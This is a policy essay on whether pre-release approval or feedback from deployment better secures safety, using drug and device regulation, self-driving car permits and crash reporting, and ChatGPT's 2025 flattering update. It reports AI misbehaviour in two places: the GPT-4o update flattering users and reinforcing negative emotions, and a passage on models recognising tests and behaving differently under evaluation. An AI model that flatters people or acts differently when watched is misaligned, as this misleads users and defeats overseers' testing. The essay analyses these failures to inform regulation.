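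Uneven monitoring, by contrast, probably made the gap look smaller. By subtraction, 103 of the 232 EU-first devices never obtained American approval, so the FDA had little reason to issue alerts about them. All 77 US-first devices were on sale in both places, and regulators in both were watching for problems.

The larger problem is that the study counted alerts and recalls rather than injuries. A recall may follow several deaths or only correct a misprinted label. Because recalls are also corrections, counting them cannot show whether European patients ended up worse off once manufacturers had fixed the problems. Hwang and colleagues also did not report how many patients received each device. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* cites one of the study's researchers as saying that European clinicians seemed to wait for American trial results before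 recommending new implants. If so, Europe gained less from early approval than the approval dates suggest.

Doctors may have to wait a long time for published trial results. Hwang and colleagues looked for the main trials of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations and found published results for 37. Five years after approval, the publication rate was 37%. The EU adopted stricter device rules in 2017, so these figures describe the earlier system.

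### Reviews that end at a deadline

Pressure on the FDA to work faster created a second natural experiment. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to collect fees from drug companies in exchange for review deadlines. The FDA later promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

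In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or if it left the market. They first reported severe problems for 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of other drugs.

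The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed that he and his colleagues had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the agency's own records omitted many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (roughly 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (roughly 11). The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three, so the result is sensitive to how a few drugs are classified.

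Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), covering a longer period and more outcomes, including safety alerts. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved in those periods again had more problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers with little time left give less attention to the final stages, when they settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

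However, a drug's approval date is not random. Reviewers may take until the deadline on drugs that are difficult to assess, and those drugs may cause more safety problems however long the review lasts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that Carpenter and colleagues had omitted obvious confounding factors such as this and had made several clear errors in their data. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written a reply to the 2008 study, had a professional interest in the result, though that does not make the criticism wrong.

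The evidence on deadlines is therefore much weaker than the evidence on European devices. If Carpenter is right, the last few weeks of a review prevent harm. If his critics are right, the FDA shortened its reviews without measurably reducing safety, and some of the earlier delay had only hurt patients. Neither result would show that the FDA could have skipped the review.

### AI devices with little clinical testing

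Software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk of heart disease also needs clearance from the FDA. Nearly all of it goes through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the product in a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then records what happens to them. The article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older product may also have had no rigorous clinical test, so gaps in evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

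*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Only about 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in that first year.

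Lee and colleagues then compared devices by the clinical evidence in their public FDA summaries. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of manufacturer, year and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch early. Public companies may also sell more units, so that faults show up sooner, and have larger departments for reporting them.

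Sales could also explain some of the validation result, if widely sold products were less likely to have a reported study. The comparison relies on what manufacturers disclosed. It leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and these might be the fastest corrections.

The corrections Lee and colleagues observed were slow. When they collected their data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. These times may overstate how long patients were at risk, because a manufacturer may have repaired most of the affected units before the FDA closes a recall. Even so, they are much longer than the four-day repair in the earlier example. Software in a hospital device can be harder to patch than other software because the device has to work with other equipment and fit into clinical routines.

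Ren and colleagues did a similar study in 2026 of 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. Both teams used the FDA's list of AI devices, so the second study is closer to another analysis of much the same evidence than to an independent replication.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device |
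|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.69% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.91% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.40% |

The raw recall rates differ by a factor of about three. The gap shrinks once the statistical model accounts for other characteristics, as the last column shows for a typical American radiology device with no reported safety problems. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still described the risk as higher because they had decided to do so whenever the modelled probability of a ratio above one was at least 80%.

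The study's method may also understate the benefit of testing. The model adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to more of those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of testing on recalls. With only 43 recalled devices, the estimates are imprecise whichever variables the model includes.

Ren and colleagues also found that recalled devices often had reports of problems with use, which can happen when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those of its original tests. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, describes a likely cause. Developers often train a device on data from one institution or population, then validate it mostly on similar data. More validation on similar data would find few of the failures that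 appear elsewhere. A prospective trial in several hospitals would find more, but monitoring after sale would still have to catch the rest.

### The cost of keeping drugs out

Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active chemical. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1, a fall of 61%. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years up to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

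Peltzman argued that having fewer new drugs was a loss because the missing ones were not useless. His argument relied on feedback: doctors and patients stop using a drug that disappoints them, so companies already had a motive to develop drugs that worked. Among 16 drugs from 1960 to 1962 that American Medical Association (AMA) reviewers had rated poorly, market share fell by an average of 12.9% a year after the first year. He concluded that the value of the lost drugs greatly exceeded the money saved on ineffective ones, and that the net effect on consumers was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

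At a decline of 12.9% a year, a poor drug takes five years to lose half its market share, which is slow feedback. Peltzman's evidence that the FDA failed to select better drugs is mixed. Committees choosing drugs for public assistance programmes in Illinois and California were no more likely to list drugs from after 1962 than earlier ones. But he also classed new drugs using the AMA's reviews, and the share he rated ineffective, or no better than a cheaper alternative, fell from 20% to just under 10%. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peltzman said that the data deserved further investigation, but concluded that the law had cut waste mainly by cutting the number of new drugs.

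Critics have proposed other causes for part of the decline, such as a shortage of easy discoveries after the productive 1950s and greater caution among companies after thalidomide. Annual introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier drop, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because a worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. On that evidence, the law may well have cut the number of new drugs introduced in the United States by about half.

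None of this shows that requiring approval before sale did more harm than good overall. Peltzman explicitly left drug safety out of the 1973 article, so his "tax" does not include any injuries that the law prevented. It estimates the cost of requiring proof that drugs work. The harm from a useless drug is usually smaller and more reversible than the harm from a poisonous one.

Delaying approval can also kill people. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of unnecessary review leads to 5,000 preventable deaths, though nobody can identify the people who would have survived. The best-known example is beta blockers given after heart attacks. A large trial published in Britain in 1975 indicated that one of them, practolol, reduced deaths, but the FDA did not approve a beta blocker for that purpose until 1981. Critics of the agency have estimated that the delay killed thousands of Americans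 a year. Practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, which became clear only after British doctors had prescribed it widely, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The delay therefore denied Americans an effective treatment for some years but also protected them from practolol's serious side effects.

Officials have stronger reasons to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die waiting for a good one. According to Carpenter and colleagues, deadlines create a different imbalance. The FDA faces a quick and certain penalty for missing a deadline, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and come years later. A regulator can therefore be too slow or too hasty, depending on which failures its critics notice.

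In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, so the case supports faster approval but offers little support for allowing sale without it.

### What an AI evaluation lacks

Proposals to copy this system for AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton's for an authority modelled on drug control, assume that testing a model before release can be as informative as a clinical trial of a drug. Clinical trials are informative because of several features that general-purpose models mostly lack.

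| Feature | New drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The same molecule in every pill | The developer can change the model, its instructions or its tools at any time |
| Its use | A named condition, dose and group of patients | Almost any request, including from people who intend harm |
| What to measure | Survival, or a measurable change in an illness | No single outcome; some victims never use the model |
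| Comparison | Random assignment to the drug or a placebo | Possible for effects on users, rarely for attacks on others |
| Effect of being tested | A placebo controls for patients' expectations | A model may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Repair | A new warning, a different dose or withdrawal | A patch within hours, unless other people hold copies |

The fifth row refers to evaluation awareness. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) illustrates it with an experiment on self-copying digital organisms. A researcher tested each mutation in isolation and eliminated the organisms that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying under test conditions, so the fast ones survived. A drug may fail outside a trial because the patients are different, but the molecule doesn't change in response to being tested.

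Korzekwa shares CFG's concern that a model can cause harm before its release. Drug law addresses a milder version of this problem. Since 1962 the FDA has regulated the testing of drugs on people as well as their sale, and an AI regulator could similarly set conditions for training and internal use. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety may be useful as part of a wider policy.

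The FDA does not require the kind of trial it expects for drugs from most medical AI devices, even though they could be tested that way. A program that looks for tumours has a defined use and a measurable outcome, and researchers can compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors do not. A regulator could ask for similar evidence when a company sells a general-purpose model for a specific purpose, such as advising patients. Certifying the same model for every purpose at once would be much harder.

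If an AI developer needed fresh approval for every change, the approval process would also delay safety fixes. Drug regulators seldom face this problem because a company cannot patch a molecule. The product in the earlier example failed 100 times a day and took four days to repair, which made 400 cases. A ten-day review of the patch would raise the total to 1,400, so the original approval process would have to make the failure 3.5 times rarer just to offset the delay. The FDA partly solves this problem for AI devices by letting a manufacturer get approval in advance for a plan of future changes. That works when the manufacturer can specify the changes beforehand, but an urgent repair to a general-purpose model often deals with a failure that nobody predicted.

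## Self-driving cars: permits, crash reports and recalls

American carmakers, unlike drug companies, do not need a regulator's approval to sell a new model. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if it turns out to have a safety defect. Those standards mostly concern brakes, airbags and other equipment, and hardly cover how a computer should drive. Some states require permits for self-driving cars, and others have chosen not to. A federal order requires companies in every state to report certain crashes.

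### Permits in California, Texas and Arizona

California issues permits in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver who can take control, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

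The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without a crash. The regulator therefore has to rely more on the safety case and on the data that companies must report, which now include system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The state can also suspend a company's permit, or, under the 2026 rules, the DMV can instead restrict the company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather.

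Arizona asks companies to certify in writing that their driverless cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. For years Texas required little beyond insurance, a data recorder and the ability to follow traffic law, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which Texas began enforcing in May 2026. Authorisation relies largely on companies' own statements, but the state can suspend an operator that endangers the public.

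Belrose predicted that AI restrictions would drive work elsewhere, and this has happened with self-driving vehicles. California excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its permits until 2026, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona in autonomous trucking. Uber started testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, and when California revoked their registrations in December 2016, Uber sent them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

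The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. California's permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death, because it would have allowed Uber to test the same car with the same kind of safety driver. But Uber left California over a $150 permit, so even a light requirement can influence where a company works.

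### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. With *p* as the chance of a death in any one mile, the 3/*p* rule gives, for 95% confidence,

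3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Under the same rule, the required distance is much shorter for events that happen more often.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
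| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These figures are minimums, because real cars will have crashes during the test. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and around 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for regulations designed to change with the technology.

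The calculation treats a car as a fixed product, but companies regularly update the software, so miles driven with an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. The argument is also older than RAND's study. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock had not mentioned earlier work from aerospace, including Littlewood and Strigini's.

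### RAND's argument against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compares releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In their estimates, waiting did not save more lives in the long term under any of the conditions they tried. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report as finding that early release also saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions.

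RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the study's 500 scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulations delay the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

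The *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) does not predict how quickly people will adopt self-driving cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Users have to supply these assumptions, which are the most important in the model. RAND assumed that more driving on public roads would lead to faster improvement, which is also the main premise of the argument for learning from use.

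A simplified version of the model can separate the value of learning from the value of having the cars sooner. Suppose 37,000 people a year would die without self-driving cars, and adoption and safety both rise in straight lines between the points in RAND's two scenarios.

| Release | Assumption about learning | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer | Cars become 90% safer by 2035, in use | 777,000 |
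| 2040, 90% safer | Waiting delays that level by five years | 400,000 |
| 2035, 90% safer | Waiting does not slow learning | 533,000 |
| 2026, 90% safer | Developers need only six years without public use | 773,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because this version leaves out growth in travel, but the ratio between the first two totals is about the same. Waiting until 2040 leads to 377,000 more deaths. If the cars became 90% safer by 2035 whether or not anyone used them, the figure would still be 244,000. About two-thirds of the extra deaths therefore come from people going without safer cars, and a third from slower learning. Waiting adds almost no deaths if developers can reach the higher standard within about six years without public use. *The Enemy of Good* describes such rapid improvement without widespread deployment as implausible.

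RAND's result is therefore stronger as an argument about the harm caused by delay than as evidence for learning from failures. It also depends on being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. The method in *Driving to Safety* would require about 22 billion miles of driving, or roughly 1,000 years with 100 cars, to show a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

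In the simplified model, a mistake about how safe the cars are at first changes the result little. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers in 2020 but still became 90% safer by 2035, they would save 771,000 lives, because few people would use them in the worst years. But the model leaves out the public's reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company when it published the study, and said he had no influence on the work.

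### Making companies report crashes

Before 2021, a self-driving car could crash without NHTSA learning that a computer had been driving. Manufacturers filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only after someone claimed that a defect was to blame, and the reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that only operated the cars generally did not have to report anything. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, from May 2026, explains that these reports were too limited and too slow to reveal defects in automated systems.

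The agency closed much of this gap with an order in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact. It applies to self-driving systems and to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For self-driving cars, a crash that requires a tow truck also counts. Companies report less serious self-driving crashes monthly if they meet certain conditions, such as damage above $1,000. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

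Although the order is a government mandate, it works by producing feedback from deployment. Companies already knew about many of their own crashes, but competitors, regulators and the public had no reliable way to find out about them. Lawmakers have since applied the same idea to incidents involving AI models.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within one day, update those reports within ten days, and file a monthly report even when nothing had happened. NHTSA found that its follow-up often started several days later, and that companies usually contacted it directly about important crashes. In 2026 it received 14 public comments, most of which supported extending the order, and it kept the relaxed version unchanged.

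The reports are better for finding defects than for measuring safety. For planning purposes, NHTSA estimates that it will receive about 5,425 reports of self-driving crashes a year, and it warns that several companies may report the same crash. The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drove, so the number of crashes could rise just because there are more cars. California's 2026 rules do require companies to report mileage.

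### Cruise and the incomplete account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing the street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then moved the car towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had gone through California's permit stages, and less than two months earlier the Public Utilities Commission had allowed it to charge for driverless rides at any hour.

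Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired concluded that employees had tried to play all of it but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they had not told officials about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service nationwide, including in Texas and Arizona, where the suspension had no legal force.

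In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision. The company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, there would have been only a 0.5% chance of such a crash in the 50,000 miles that California now requires in a testing phase. Driving on public roads revealed a failure that ordinary test driving would almost certainly not have revealed. But engineers could have considered beforehand what a car should do when someone is trapped under it, and a good safety case would cover that situation.

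Cruise might have corrected the software without pressure from the DMV, but it kept running driverless cars for three weeks after the crash. It also left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

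The case weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for relaxing the reporting order, because Cruise had contacted regulators promptly but left out the most important fact. The case also tests Kalra's warning about a backlash. The crash contributed to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business but did not halt the industry, since Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, continued to expand.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has by far the largest published record of driverless travel in the United States. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, after adjusting for injuries not reported to the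 police and for where in each city the cars drove.

Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, those that injured cyclists 82%, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections 96%. The serious-injury result is based on a few Waymo crashes, so it is less precise than the results for all injuries. Waymo later reported a similar 91% reduction in crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles through September 2025.

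Waymo's own employees did the analysis, chose how to adjust the benchmark, and supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the number of crashes against the federal reports, so mandatory reporting is useful even when a company publishes its own results. Waymo staff also co-wrote a separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used a different kind of record, insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

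The record on deaths is much less informative. At the 2024 national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles of human driving would involve roughly 1.5 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 3/*p* rule would only put their rate below 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the national average. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which another driver hit a line of stopped vehicles at high speed.

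Waymo's results also bear on RAND's premise that rapid improvement without widespread deployment is implausible. The 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025 are only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in one year. Apparently a company with a fleet of a few thousand cars can make them much safer than human drivers, at least on the city streets it has chosen. But this took a long time, since Google's project began in 2009 and Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. Waymo combined long testing with gradual release, so we can't tell from its record how safe the cars would have been with only one of them.

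### Recalls and the school-bus failures

When Waymo identifies a fault, it can send new software to every car, so a recall need not involve a garage visit. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because their software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an unusual angle. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later and finished in January. The crashes also show a weakness in the harm formula, which assumes that uses are independent. Every car had the same fault, and the second crash came long before anyone could repair it.

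The school-bus failures took much longer to correct. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passes during the autumn, including at least five after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and said that all of them had received the fix by 17 November. The district reported more violations in December and January, and the NTSB opened its own investigation.

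The case met several conditions for successful feedback. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations, the cars responsible were easy to identify, no child had been hurt, and Waymo had an obvious commercial reason to fix the problem. But the first repair didn't work reliably. The failures continued for about five months, far longer than the four-day repair described earlier, and during that time the public's safety depended partly on luck.

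The federal crash reports would not have revealed the problem, because passing a bus without hitting anything is not a crash. NHTSA can investigate other incidents, but someone has to bring them to its attention, as the school district did in Austin. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. Texas law prevented the city from imposing such a limit, and the new state authorisation was not yet in force. California's current rules would allow the DMV to restrict where a fleet operates.

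The failures also make it harder to use average injury rates as a standard. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that reducing total harm is only the starting point for judging whether a car is safe enough. Waymo could have a far lower injury rate than human drivers and still endanger children at bus stops.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could intervene. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. Tesla had not published an exact mileage, but outside estimates based on its charts put the total at about 800,000 miles, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 104,000.

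Kalra and Paddock give a national rate for human drivers of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 262,000 miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes. Tesla's figure looks several times worse, even with employees on board to prevent crashes. However, reports under the federal order can include minor contacts that human drivers would never report, and the national rate includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The data therefore justify concern, but they aren't comparable enough to calculate a reliable ratio between the two rates.

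Tesla also withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential business information, which made it hard to tell which ones its software had caused. The NHTSA order lets companies request confidentiality for the description, the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. NHTSA still receives the full report, so it can learn from details that the public and other companies cannot see.

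### Comparing states

Tesla's experience shows how much permit rules affect what companies offer. In Texas, it was able to start carrying passengers with no one in the driver's seat. In California, where it held only a permit for testing with a safety driver as of early 2026, its employees drove passengers using driver-assistance software. The permit requirement clearly delayed Tesla's driverless service in California, but whether it prevented injuries is much harder to establish.

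A simple comparison of crash rates between the two states would not isolate the effect of permits. The states differ in their roads, speeds, weather and human drivers, whose crash rates serve as the benchmark. Companies also choose where to start, and may begin in an easier city or send a less mature system to a state with looser rules. The same company may use safety drivers in one state and none in another. Calculating crash rates also takes mileage data, which is available mainly where a state requires companies to report it or a company volunteers it.

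A state's rules also affect cars in other states. Waymo uses largely the same driving software in Phoenix and San Francisco, so work it does to meet California's rules may protect passengers in Arizona, and its California cars may be safer because of what it learns in Arizona. Cruise's suspension in California ended its driverless service in Texas as well. If permits make cars safer everywhere, comparing states will show little difference in safety even though the permits work.

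A better comparison would follow several companies as each introduces the same system in similar cities with and without a permit requirement, and count injury crashes per mile from the first day. California's opening to heavy trucks and the start of Texas's authorisation system, both in 2026, could provide some of this evidence. Researchers would still have to separate the effects of the new rules from those of changes in software and fleet size. They would also need many more miles to compare deaths. At about one death per 100 million miles, detecting a 20% difference between two states' fleets would take billions of miles in each state.

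## ChatGPT's flattering update and the limits of user feedback

A serious self-driving car failure usually leaves a damaged vehicle or a video recording, but a chatbot's failure may leave only a private conversation, which the user may have enjoyed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised and agreed with people so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI took much longer to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress, which are now the subject of dozens of lawsuits. No American regulator had to approve the update, so its safety depended on OpenAI's own tests and on how fast the company could correct a mistake.

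### Training on approval

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it gave praise or agreement that the facts did not justify. It also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and other negative emotions. On 29 April, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account of the training and testing.

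OpenAI first trains a chatbot on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, with several reward signals that score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and compliance with the Model Spec. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data, and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

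Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With one new signal added, the candid answer still leads by 2 points, so an engineer who tested each new signal separately would see no problem. With two added, the answers tie, and with all three, the flattering answer leads by 2 points.

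A small lead can have a large effect. One common form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Full training with this penalty multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a candid one by e^(*d*/*b*), where *d* is the flattering answer's lead in points and *b* is the strength of the penalty. If *b* is 1, a two-point deficit cuts the odds to about 14% of their original value, while a two-point lead multiplies them by 7.4. Going from one new signal to three turns that deficit into that lead, which makes the odds of flattery about 55 times higher.

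Users reward flattery partly because they rate a reply soon after reading it, based on how it feels. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound usually can't judge the answer. If ChatGPT praises a bad plan, the user may click thumbs-up that day and lose money a year later, but training uses only the click. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Anthropic, found that people, and the models developers train to predict people's preferences, sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. This is close to Wentworth's objection that training on human ratings favours the mistakes people overlook. In April 2025, however, ChatGPT's flattery became so extreme that many users noticed it.

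### Tests that missed the flattery

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

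The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

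The A/B test had a basic weakness because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that has learned to win approval should score well on those ratings. Testing the model on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. The 3/*p* rule doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only if testers recognise failures, and users could rate flattery as a success.

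A small test could have been enough to check the update for flattery. If a model flatters people in one of every 20 replies to prompts that invite flattery, 60 such prompts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one example. A fair test would also compare the update with the previous version, because chatbots flatter people to some extent anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattering replies from 10% to 20%, testers would need about 200 prompts for each version. Agreeing on what counts as flattery would be the hard part, but expert testers or a second model could grade a few hundred replies in about a day.

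The episode is weak evidence that some failures appear only in real use, because OpenAI already knew about this problem and had not made a test for it a condition of release. OpenAI reasonably points out that its tests will never catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems of tone and style.

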